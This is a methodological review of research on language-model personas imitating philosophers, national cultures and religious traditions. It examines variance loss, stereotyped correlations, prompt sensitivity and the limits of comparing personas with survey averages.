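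Some of this uniformity arises because Shi and Haupt set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. A model that gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40% will then produce the first practically every time, so philosophers with similar profiles get identical answers. A higher temperature would restore some variety, but perhaps not much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers put each of 100 American opinion-survey questions to the same personas 50 times. In 57% of cases, a persona gave the same answer every time. Shi and Haupt leave the equivalent test on philosophers to future work.

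The human data is incomplete too, with 81% of the possible answers missing. The average philosopher in the sample has 19 public answers, although everyone who completed the 2020 survey went through at least 50 questions. Shi and Haupt think philosophers skipped questions outside their expertise, but some may also have kept answers private. If people mostly publish the views they feel sure of, the sample contains too many firm acceptances and rejections, which inflates human variance. The sample's geography probably lowers it, because North American philosophers make up 74% of the sample, compared with 50% of the full survey, and a narrower group is likely to disagree less.

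Between 30% and 64% of the models' answers are also missing. Shi and Haupt attribute this to refusals and to replies that their software could not read, but the software read every reply from GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude. The way the answers were coded may be the cause. If the analysis tracks virtue ethics and a persona says only that it accepts deontology, its view of virtue ethics may be left blank, and the calculation then omits a real disagreement.

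The loss of variety is still the study's most secure finding, because it appears in all seven models and in other research. Its size is much less certain. On their project page, Shi and Haupt report a variance of 0.071 for humans and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models, a larger gap than in the paper.

In other surveys, the loss of variance ranges from severe to mild. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared personas with World Values Survey respondents in Singapore. The personas kept about 24% of the human standard deviation, or roughly 6% of the variance, compared with 42 to 69% for Shi and Haupt's models. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept 84 to 85% of the variance in a Mandarin-language survey, while a random forest, a conventional statistical model, kept 72%. But the best language model got only 52% of answers right, so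 much of the variance it kept must have come from attributing answers to the wrong people.

Models also tend to agree with one another when they aren't given a profile. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes an experiment by the philosopher David Freeborn, who asked a range of models the PhilPapers questions. The models often gave the same answer to questions that divide philosophers. For example, they favored vegetarianism or veganism, while 48% of the philosophers surveyed think eating meat is permissible. A short professional profile may do little to change these default answers.

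### Specialists who fit the stereotype

The personas disagreed too little overall, but some of their disagreements matched their specialties far too closely. Among GPT-5.1's personas, specializing in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with accepting the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The full human survey shows no significant link between the two. Specializing in logic had a correlation of 0.89 with accepting logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. Both correlations probably arose because the specialty and the view have similar names.

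Ancient philosophy is a subtler case. One survey question asks whether practical reason, the kind of reasoning that guides action, works as Aristotle, Hume or Kant thought. Very roughly, Hume held that reason serves desires, Kant that it can guide action independently of them, and Aristotle that it aims at living well and depends on good character. Someone who spends a career reading Aristotle might well be drawn to his view. Specialists in ancient philosophy do favor it more often than other philosophers, but the size of the gap depends on the source:

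| Source | Specialists' lead over other philosophers |
|---|---|
| Full 2020 survey | 26 points |
| Sample of 277 | 1.9 points |
| Average of the seven models | 68.9 points |

About 39% of all respondents in the full survey favored the Aristotelian view, so a 26-point lead means that a little over 60% of the specialists favored it and more than a third did not. The models' average lead of 68.9 points means that at least 69% of the specialist personas favored it and at most 31% of the others did.

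The 1.9 points are almost no evidence, because the sample contains fewer than five specialists for this comparison and one person changing their mind would move the specialists' percentage by 20 points or more. Shi and Haupt list the case among their "candidate spurious" effects, but the full survey suggests that the link is real and that the models made it more than two and a half times as large. This is caricature in the strict sense, an exaggeration of a real difference between the group and others. All seven models produced it with high statistical significance, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test treats the personas as independent people, while personas with similar prompts at temperature 0 are nearly copies of one another.

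Even a link that Shi and Haupt count as correct looks inflated. In the full survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, 61 percentage points more than other philosophers. The correlation between this specialism and theism is 0.88 in GPT-5.1's answers but at most 0.29 among real philosophers, because 0.29 is the highest correlation in the whole survey. The human correlation is low because these specialists are few and most theists work in other fields. Squaring the correlations shows that specialism accounts for about 77% of the variance in GPT-5.1's answers about God, compared with at most 8% among real philosophers. Theists who work in fields such as language or logic must therefore be very rare among the personas.

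The models do not exaggerate every link. Across some 9,000 pairs of profile details and views, the average correlation was slightly weaker in the models (0.077 to 0.091) than in the human sample (0.099). Sparse data produce large correlations by chance, which raises the human average and probably also explains why the strongest correlation is 0.57 in the sample but 0.29 in the full survey. Shi and Haupt also report that 13 to 18% of the models' links were statistically significant, against about 5% for humans, but the models gave two to four times as many answers, which makes significance easier to reach. Comparing individual links with the full survey gives better evidence than either the average correlation or the share of significant links.

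### Which views go together

Shi and Haupt compared the overall pattern of disagreement using principal component analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together and combines each set into a single scale. In politics, the main scale might run from left to right, and a person's position on it would predict their answers about taxes, immigration and policing. Disagreement is simpler when a few scales explain more of the variation in answers.

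Six scales explained 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers and 28 to 34% among the personas. The main human scale combined questions from across philosophy, such as whether contradictions can be true, whether philosophy makes progress and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. The five most important questions on Claude's main scale came from only two topics, consciousness and arguments for God's existence. Shi and Haupt conclude that the models group questions by surface topic and miss the deeper connections that philosophers see.

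Missing answers make the correlations between questions much less reliable than they made the variance, because a correlation can use only the people who answered both questions. An average of 53 philosophers answered each question. If the gaps fell at random, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Even if the same people answered every question, there would be only 53. The paper's main text and appendix also list different questions as the most important on the main human scale, with only two of the five in common, which is another reason to doubt the result.

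For the same reason, a weak match between the human and model correlations proves little. Question by question, the two sets correlated at no more than 0.16 for any model, but even a perfect set of personas would score poorly against such noisy data. The finding that models organize philosophical views incorrectly is plausible but unproven. Someone could test it properly with the full survey's individual answers, as Shi and Haupt suggest.

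### Why religion and applied ethics came out worst

Shi and Haupt also measured how far each persona's answers fell from the real philosopher's, using root-mean-square error, which gives a typical distance on the scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.19 for philosophy of science, 0.27 for applied ethics, about the same for logic, and 0.37 for philosophy of religion. The error was largest on the question of whether one would choose immortality, followed by the questions about the strongest argument for theism and the choice between capitalism and socialism.

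Their explanation is that these answers depend on personal conviction, which a professional profile does not reveal. Knowing that someone took a PhD in Toronto in 1998 and works on causation doesn't help much in guessing whether they believe in God.

The models' errors also partly reflect how much philosophers disagree. Human answers varied most on arguments for theism (variance 0.17), where always predicting the average answer would give an error of about 0.41. The models' error there was 0.45, one of their highest but only slightly worse than this baseline. Their lowest error was 0.11, on the question of which beings have minds. Humans hardly disagreed on that question, so the baseline error would be about 0.04, and the models did worse relative to it than they did on theism.

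The models also varied a great deal. Claude's error on religion was 0.19, lower than its error on metaphysics, while Llama's was 0.69. At least one model therefore did well on religion, although a low average error doesn't show whether it attributed belief to the right minority of philosophers.

### More accurate and less varied

Shi and Haupt trained Llama further to test whether preference tuning could repair these faults. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. They built 3,434 pairs from the answers of 226 philosophers. In each pair, the preferred answer was the philosopher's own and the other was its reverse, so "accept" became "reject".

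Tuning more than halved Llama's error on religion (0.69 to 0.32) and applied ethics (0.54 to 0.25). But variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every persona now gave the same answer. Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too few examples and a training method that favors a single "correct" position. The training method would be another case where rewarding accuracy favors the majority answer. About 75% of philosophers think capital punishment impermissible, so roughly three training pairs in four would push the model toward that answer. On some questions, however, such as the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, the personas' answers became much more varied after tuning.

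Although diversity fell, Shi and Haupt report that the correlation structure improved. Their measure compares the mix of weak, moderate and strong correlations in the human and model answers, and the distance between the two fell by 60%. This improvement is limited because a model can have the right number of strong correlations but between the wrong questions. When they compared the correlations pair by pair, the match rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, well below the 0.156 that Claude reached without any tuning. The human data are so sparse that even this small gain may be noise.

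### A study that reported a close match

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They used an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. Respondents had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100, such as "Electrons exist" and "Physicists discover imperceptible objects". They then had GPT-3.5-turbo, now long obsolete, impersonate all 535 respondents.

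The average persona rating differed from the average human rating by 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Newer models did about as well on the physicists, with differences of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that a human judge probably couldn't tell the personas from the humans, and that personas could complement human participants in research.

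The prompts revealed some of the answers. A prompt might tell the model, "Your position in the debate on scientific realism is structural realism", and then ask it to rate a statement that summarizes structural realism. This tests whether the model knows what the label means, which is useful but much easier than inferring a philosopher's views from their career. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera reply that personas with the same position still gave different ratings, which they explain by the philosophers' other attributes. But the philosopher prompt they print contains no other attributes, so the differences more likely come from random variation in the model's output.

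The stated positions cannot fully explain the match, though. The physicists' prompts gave only the type of work, field and years of experience, and their averages matched just as well. The researchers scored both groups by average ratings, which personas can match without reproducing any of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement was missing from the personas' ratings. The human standard deviation was larger than the personas' by 14.7 points on average for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or piled up at one end, while the personas' ratings formed a bell curve, so a judge who saw whole distributions could often tell the people from the personas. The researchers also acknowledge that the similarity between individual people and their personas "can be limited". The study's findings on variety therefore agree with Shi and Haupt's.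 Its good result concerns how closely the personas matched people's average rating on each item, which Shi and Haupt did not set out to test.

The personas were also more consistent than the people. A persona that agreed with one realist statement was more likely than a person to agree with the others and reject the opposing ones. On a coherence scale from 0 to 50, the personas scored 7.7 points higher than the physicists and 5.0 higher than the philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest, provocatively, that this might make machines the better philosophers. In a persona, though, the extra consistency is an error, because real people's views fit together imperfectly. Having the model rate all 30 statements in a single reply may have encouraged it.

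*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found the same problem in simulated political personas. Their views on different issues were too strongly correlated, the parties were too far apart, and personas within a party were too alike. Adding randomness weakened the correlations mainly by making each persona's answers less stable, so raising the temperature would be a poor fix for the simulated philosophers too.

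The PhilPapers study found that models overstate differences between groups, but the study of physicists and philosophers found that they understate one. Human physicists scored 4.3 points higher than human philosophers on a measure of realism, while the physicist personas scored only 2.3 points higher than the philosopher personas. The studies differ perhaps because "philosophy of biology" and "ancient philosophy" each suggest a particular answer to one of the PhilPapers questions, whereas working in condensed matter physics doesn't suggest an opinion on whether electrons exist independently of theories.

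## How far does naming a culture move a model toward its values?

Large surveys have recorded the values of people in much of the world, so a Nigerian persona is easier to check than a Kantian one. Researchers usually create such a persona through cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture. They then compare its answers with those of people who live there.

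Most of these tests use the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since the 1980s, with the seventh lasting from 2017 to 2022. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its measures to draw a cultural map on which every country is a point. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, the acceptability of homosexuality, the acceptability of abortion, an index of national priorities, and an index of the qualities children should learn.

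The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Societies on the left put economic and physical security first, while those on the right put more weight on tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom, such as religion, obedience and conventional family life, to secular values at the top. Principal component analysis, the technique Shi and Haupt applied to philosophers' views, turns each respondent's ten answers into two coordinates. A country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates.

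### The founding study

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published version 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They first asked the ten questions without mentioning a country, using the prompt "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They then asked again for each of 107 countries and territories, adding that the person was born and lived there. They averaged the results over ten versions of each prompt to reduce the influence of wording. They tested only one version on GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could test more.

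The error is the straight-line distance on the map between the model's point and the country's. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression but varied more on the traditional–secular axis.

Durmus and colleagues had already studied this Western skew in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports that the 2023 study found a model's default answers to be closer to those of some national populations than others, and that naming a country shifted the answers but did not make them match that country's own.

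Tao and colleagues found a larger benefit from naming the country, especially with the GPT-4 models:

| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Countries that got closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The often-quoted figure of 71 to 81% for the later models comes from the last column, which is a poor measure of how much a model improved. GPT-3 moved closer to the values of more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average gain was only a third as large.

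Naming the country in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers much closer to Jordan's, reducing the distance from 4.10 to 0.36. For Taiwan, the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Andorra, Finland, Luxembourg and Switzerland had all been less than 0.6 units from the model's default answers, but ended more than 2.2 units away when they were named. Since asking GPT-4o to answer as a Finn moved its answers away from Finland's, the original match was a coincidence and not evidence that the model could reproduce Finnish views.

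This also makes the share of improved countries hard to interpret. After prompting, GPT-4o was still 1.57 units off on average, so prompting was likely to worsen the match for countries that began closer than that and improve it for countries that began farther away. A model with the same knowledge of every country but a default position near Jordan would have improved for a very different set of countries.

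Part of the remaining distance comes from the method. One of the ten questions asks whether most people can be trusted. If 30% of a country says yes, the national average lies between the two possible answers, and a persona that has to pick one cannot match it. Averaging over ten nearly identical prompts helps only if the model's answer varies. Even a perfect imitation of a typical citizen would usually not match the country's position.

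### Closer, but in the wrong direction

A single distance can also hide a mistake. Suppose that a culture lies at (−1, −1) on the map, so it leans toward survival and traditional values. A model's default answers put it at (1.5, 1). When the prompt names the culture, the answers move to (0.5, 1.5). The two distances are

- default: √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.20
- prompted: √(1.5² + 2.5²) = 2.92

The distance fell by 9%, so this culture would count as a success. The persona's error fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on the horizontal axis, but it grew from 2 to 2.5 on the vertical axis, because the model became more secular when playing someone from a more traditional society. The model moved in a direction 65 degrees away from the direction of the culture. Its default answers would have been a better guide to religion and family life there.

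In *Prompt and Prejudice*, a Princeton thesis covering eight models and eight countries, Rajesh (2026) found that naming a country often reduced a model's distance from that country's values. However, smaller distances did not always coincide with movement in the right direction.

Errors can cancel within an axis as well. A persona that overstates both the importance of God and the acceptability of abortion may still land at the right height on the map, because the first error moves it down and the second moves it up. In Tao and colleagues' version, the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so the map can miss many such errors. Reporting the error on each of the ten questions would reveal them.

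### Newer models

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They asked each model how a country's population would divide among the possible answers, rather than asking for a single answer. They repeated every question ten times and averaged the results.

Naming the country reduced the average distance by 61% (Qwen) to 71% (Gemini), compared with 35 to 39% for the GPT-4 models in Tao and colleagues' study. The two maps use different units, and on the newer one the average country is 0.40 units from the center. With the country named, the models were off by 0.15 to 0.24 units. Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression, but by no more than 0.12 units, and Gemini showed no such bias. So naming a country in the prompt removes most of these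 models' Western skew on this map.

Better models are probably only part of the explanation. Asking for percentages means the model no longer has to match an average with a single answer, but it also changes the task from speaking as a member of a population to describing that population. Earlier research found models that could describe a distribution but not sample from it, so a model may be able to do one task and not the other. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of including a country in the prompt, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The framing of the task strongly affected how well the answers matched human ones, and naming a country sometimes made the match worse. Daryani and colleagues' results therefore show that recent models know a good deal about national averages, but not that they can answer as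 a Nigerian or a Finn would.

Accuracy also varied by country. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan was also among GPT-4o's worst results in the older study.

The models' knowledge was out of date too. When the prompt gave no year, Claude's answers best matched a survey that was on average 7.0 years older than the latest one. The lag was 6.0 years for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. Naming the year of the latest survey did not help. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model estimate covered only 45 to 68% of the real change. Six other countries had reversed course, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. At Zimbabwe's turning point in 2012, Claude's estimates changed direction almost exactly as the country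 had, but moved only 19% as far.

Models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in training, which is a common worry about testing them with it. If these models were simply reciting the tables, they should have done better when told which year to use, but they did not. Their answers seem to reflect a general and somewhat dated picture of each country.

### Can a better prompt help?

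Tao and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used software called DSPy to search for better ones. A second model proposed instructions, and the software measured how close each one brought the persona's values to those of a set of countries and kept the best one. The researchers then tested that instruction on countries the search had not used and compared the results with those from a plain prompt, "You are a citizen of X."

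The table shows the average distances for five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The map has the same scale as Tao and colleagues'. The last column is for the search method that worked best overall.

| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of X" | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
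| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The plain prompt naming a country helped every model, so the benefit is not limited to OpenAI's closed systems. Optimizing the prompt helped four of the five models further but made Llama 3.3 worse. Optimization also depended on having a capable model propose the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the optimized prompts were often no better than the plain one, or worse.

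The search optimized only for a shorter distance on the map, so it could select a prompt whose errors cancel out. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee culturally appropriate behavior in a long conversation or a policy document. The table doesn't show whether Llama 4 became better at portraying Jordanians or only at answering the ten questions.

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents another option, CultureSPA, which trains a model on data it produces itself. The model writes about 13,000 survey questions and answers each one twice, first as itself and then as a person from a named country. When the two answers differ, the second becomes a training example. For Llama 3 8B, the average score across 18 countries was 62.3 out of 100 with no country named, 66.2 with cultural prompting and 68.0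 after training.

The additional gain is small, and no one from those countries supplied the training answers. The method trains a model to rely more on its existing assumptions about a country, whether or not they are accurate. Because it keeps only the questions on which a country seems to differ from the default, it may even encourage caricature. The score wouldn't reveal this because it compares the model only with the most common answer in each country.

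### Does the language of the prompt matter?

A user could also signal a culture by writing in its language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) separated the effects of language and country. They translated 63 questions into 11 languages and put them to ten models, with and without asking for a particular cultural perspective. The questions came from the World Values Survey and from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures.

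Naming the culture and switching the language both affected the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to people's real views. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.

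A prompt in Arabic can move a model toward Egyptian values less than an English prompt that mentions Egypt. The model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it unless the prompt names the culture. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often gave English-centric responses in other languages, and that stating the cultural context made the responses much more local. Another possible reason is that the model is worse at the language. In preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 matched Chinese respondents less well in Chinese than in English, which they attributed to its weaker Chinese. A language also doesn't always identify a single culture, since Spanish could indicate Mexico, Spain or Bolivia.

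Models' answers change with language, but the change may be unrelated to the speakers' values. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined how the position that models treat as politically neutral shifts across 16 languages. For each of 11 topics, the shifts had no significant correlation with the values that speakers reported in the World Values Survey. With only 16 languages, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

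A model's country of origin might also matter. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and of ErnieBot, a Chinese chatbot. On established psychological scales, each largely reflected the norms, values and thinking styles of the culture that produced its training data. This seems to contradict Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, who found very similar patterns in all ten of their models regardless of origin. The two findings may be compatible, because ErnieBot could be closer to China than ChatGPT is while both are still closer to the Netherlands than to China on most survey questions. But Tan and colleagues tested old models, and their result is weak evidence that a current Chinese model would play a Chinese persona better.

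### What a country's name adds

The cultural map is based on ten questions that researchers have asked models many times. Wang instead used 42 questions from the European Social Survey, on topics from trust in the police to health, and covered 30 countries. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, played personas based on 685 real respondents per country. For each question, Wang calculated each country's average answer and checked whether the countries that scored high among real people also scored high among the personas.

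When Qwen's prompts gave only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03, so the personas did not reflect differences between countries. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, the same as the name alone produced. A full profile of 20 characteristics, including education, income and politics, produced only 0.44.

Giving the personas a wrong country confirmed that the model was using the name. On questions with a straightforward answer scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. But these personas did not represent their assigned countries well either. The rest of the profile still described someone from elsewhere, and the model's answers did not favor either country.

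A correlation of 0.52 means that the model ranked countries moderately well, though the personas' answers could still be wrong. Wang compared the personas with a simple method that uses no language model and estimates a country's average as the average of its neighbors. This method ranked the countries about as well (0.55) and estimated their answers much more accurately, with a typical error of about 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the model. If survey data exists for nearby countries, these personas add very little. Within countries, the personas' answers were almost unrelated to those of the individuals they were based on, with a median correlation of at most 0.03.

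Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are much weaker than the models Daryani and colleagues tested, and those models placed countries fairly accurately. A current frontier model might well beat the average of a country's neighbors. But until someone runs that comparison, a high correlation between personas and countries isn't enough to show that the personas are useful.

### Question format and option order

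On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backward. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. This is surprising because a model with no information about the countries would score around zero. Ten of the 11 questions used reversed scales, on which, for instance, a low number means strong agreement, and the prompt gave only the numbers. When Wang labeled both ends of the scale in words in a follow-up with 22 questions, naming the country improved the ranking on eight of the ten reversed questions. Qwen apparently had roughly accurate information about which countries are more tolerant but applied the scale in reverse.

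In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that problems of this kind undermine the whole approach. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries. An evaluator could therefore make a model's answers look closer to those of Japan or Nigeria by rearranging the options.

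They also tried to steer the models toward 15 countries. The distance between the models' answers and people's was 6.1 times the typical distance between people from different countries. Optimizing the prompts on half of the questions reduced this to 1.9 times, so the average answers of Brazilians were still a better guide to what Indonesians think than a model playing an Indonesian. Some of this gap probably comes from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which naturally lie closer to each other. Wang's comparison with neighboring countries avoids that problem and supports the same conclusion.

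*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the default part of Tao and colleagues' experiment with 12 models. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1. Mistral's shift was larger than the average distance that cultural prompting removed for any of Tao and colleagues' models. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from wording and random variation was larger than the differences between models.

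One defense of these measurements is that models still skew Western even if their exact positions are noisy. In Nguyen and Ahmad's own results, all ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map fell in its self-expression half, including three versions of Qwen and another Chinese model, Yi. Their 42% figure concerns whether the map can be used to distinguish models from each other, which is harder than distinguishing GPT-4o's position from Jordan's.

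Better procedures can also remove some of the instability. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and found that no particular wording had a systematic effect. Labeling the ends of the scale fixed most of the reversed rankings in Wang's study. Asking for percentages may help too. Daryani and colleagues cite a study in which models' answer distributions under different wordings correlated at more than 0.96, which is reassuring, although the correlation can be high even if every answer shifts. Khan and colleagues themselves write that their work does not show cultural evaluations to be fundamentally invalid.

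These replies are convincing about the broad pattern but much less so about small differences. Different research teams, using different models and wordings, have found that default answers lean toward self-expression. But to show that one prompt brings a persona 0.2 units closer to Brazil, a study would need evidence that reordering the answer options wouldn't do the same.

### A national average is not a culture

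Even a persona that matched its country's average position exactly could misrepresent many of the people who live there. In a hypothetical country, 85% of people belong to a majority whose average answer on a ten-point scale is 8, and 15% belong to a minority whose average is 3. The national average is 7.25. A persona that answers 7 is only 0.25 points from the national average but four points from the minority's. If the minority's average rose from 3 to 5, the national average would rise by only 0.3, so a test against national averages can barely detect whether a model accounts for the minority. Bringing a model closer to the average may also reduce the variety of its answers, a trade-off that *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines.

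Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, describe a dispute about how much nations matter to people's values. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. Wightman, Bied and De Bie's study supports a middle position. They put 45 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without assigning a persona, and measured how far each of 50,116 respondents agreed with the models.

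Agreement with the models was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were also gaps of 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims and 0.04 between the most and least financially comfortable. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority agreed with the models less than average. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7 to 28% of the variation among individuals, about as much as 15 social characteristics together or more. Adjusting for those characteristics hardly changed the differences between countries. Nationality is therefore informative, but it leaves most of the variation among individuals unexplained. The Western skew also exists within Europe, where the models' default answers are closest to those of richer and better-educated people.

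Regions get even less attention than minorities. Tao and colleagues' map has one point for India and one for the United States. Wang's full profiles specified a region, but removing it made no reliable difference to how well the personas ranked countries. That test could not show whether personas from Sicily and Milan differed the way real Sicilians and Milanese do, and researchers studying national averages have no reason to check.

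The wording of a prompt determines which members of a diaspora it covers. Tao and colleagues specified a person born and living in the same country, which excludes every emigrant and immigrant. Eren and colleagues used "You are a citizen of X," which includes a Turkish citizen in Berlin but excludes a foreign resident of Istanbul, even though surveys such as the European one interview residents of any nationality. Kurds, who live in several countries and have no state, don't appear on the map. A persona for a second-generation immigrant has to combine two sets of cues, and Wang's experiment with mismatched countries suggests that small models, at least, handle such combinations badly.

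The survey questions themselves can leave out important values. *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, added 15 questions of its own to cover local ideas that international surveys might miss. The researchers looked for candidates by asking ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and other chatbots which values are typical of Sri Lanka, and then discussed the suggestions as a group. Any value that all the chatbots overlooked could enter the survey only if the researchers thought of it themselves.

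## How well do models speak for religious traditions?

Many religions, unlike nations, have an authoritative account of what their members should believe. The Catholic Church, for example, teaches that the bread and wine at Mass become the body and blood of Christ. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American Catholics in 2019, 31% said they believed this, and 69% said the bread and wine are symbols. Among those who attended Mass every week, 63% accepted the teaching.

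The prompt "You are a Catholic" alone doesn't specify whose beliefs the model should match. The Church teaches that the bread at Communion becomes the body of Christ, and most weekly Mass-goers believe this, but most American Catholics consider the bread a symbol. A persona that calls it a symbol therefore agrees with the majority but contradicts a central doctrine.

Traditions also contain rival schools. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which accept one another as valid but often disagree. For example, they disagree about whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, as the Prophet Muhammad once did for a ruler called the Najashi. Hanafi and Maliki jurists consider this a privilege of the Prophet alone, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists think anyone may do it. A persona described only as "a Muslim scholar" could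 cite real scholarship and still give a Shafi'i Muslim the Hanafi answer.

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) calls this kind of error "tradition-flattening". One example is answering a Catholic's question as if an evangelical Protestant had asked it. Chao's benchmark of 120 Christian scenarios shows how easily an evaluator could make the same mistake. It ranks doctrines as primary, secondary or tertiary. This Protestant scheme makes ordination and the sacraments secondary, although Catholics regard them as part of what the Church is. To compensate, the scoring rules for Catholic questions penalize answers that treat defined dogma as private opinion.

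Detailed instructions about such distinctions improved the scores of all 14 models Chao tested, by 3.96 points on average. But the score also covers safety, such as noticing when someone needs a doctor or a lawyer, so the gain doesn't show that Catholics would recognize the Catholic answers as theirs. Three judge models gave the scores, and Chao wants comparisons with qualified human reviewers before anyone makes strong claims about which model is best.

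### Islamic law by school

Islamic law allows more direct tests, because reference works list the rulings of each school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 120 questions from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia, on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage. The models were asked for each school's ruling, in English and in Arabic. The best model, GPT-4o, was fully correct 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic.

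The drop in Arabic is less serious than it looks, because completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the other answers no longer graded correct were graded "partially correct", a grade an answer could also get for including extra relevant information. GPT-4o also drafted the reference answers, translated them and graded the results. People checked its drafts and a sample of its grades, but their agreement with its Arabic grades was only moderate.

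In English, GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi rulings (56%) than on Maliki ones (37%), perhaps because there is more Hanafi material online. In Arabic, the gap was only four points. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-4o with Arabic multiple-choice questions, and the model did slightly worse on Hanafi than on Maliki law. The Hanafi advantage therefore probably comes from English-language sources.

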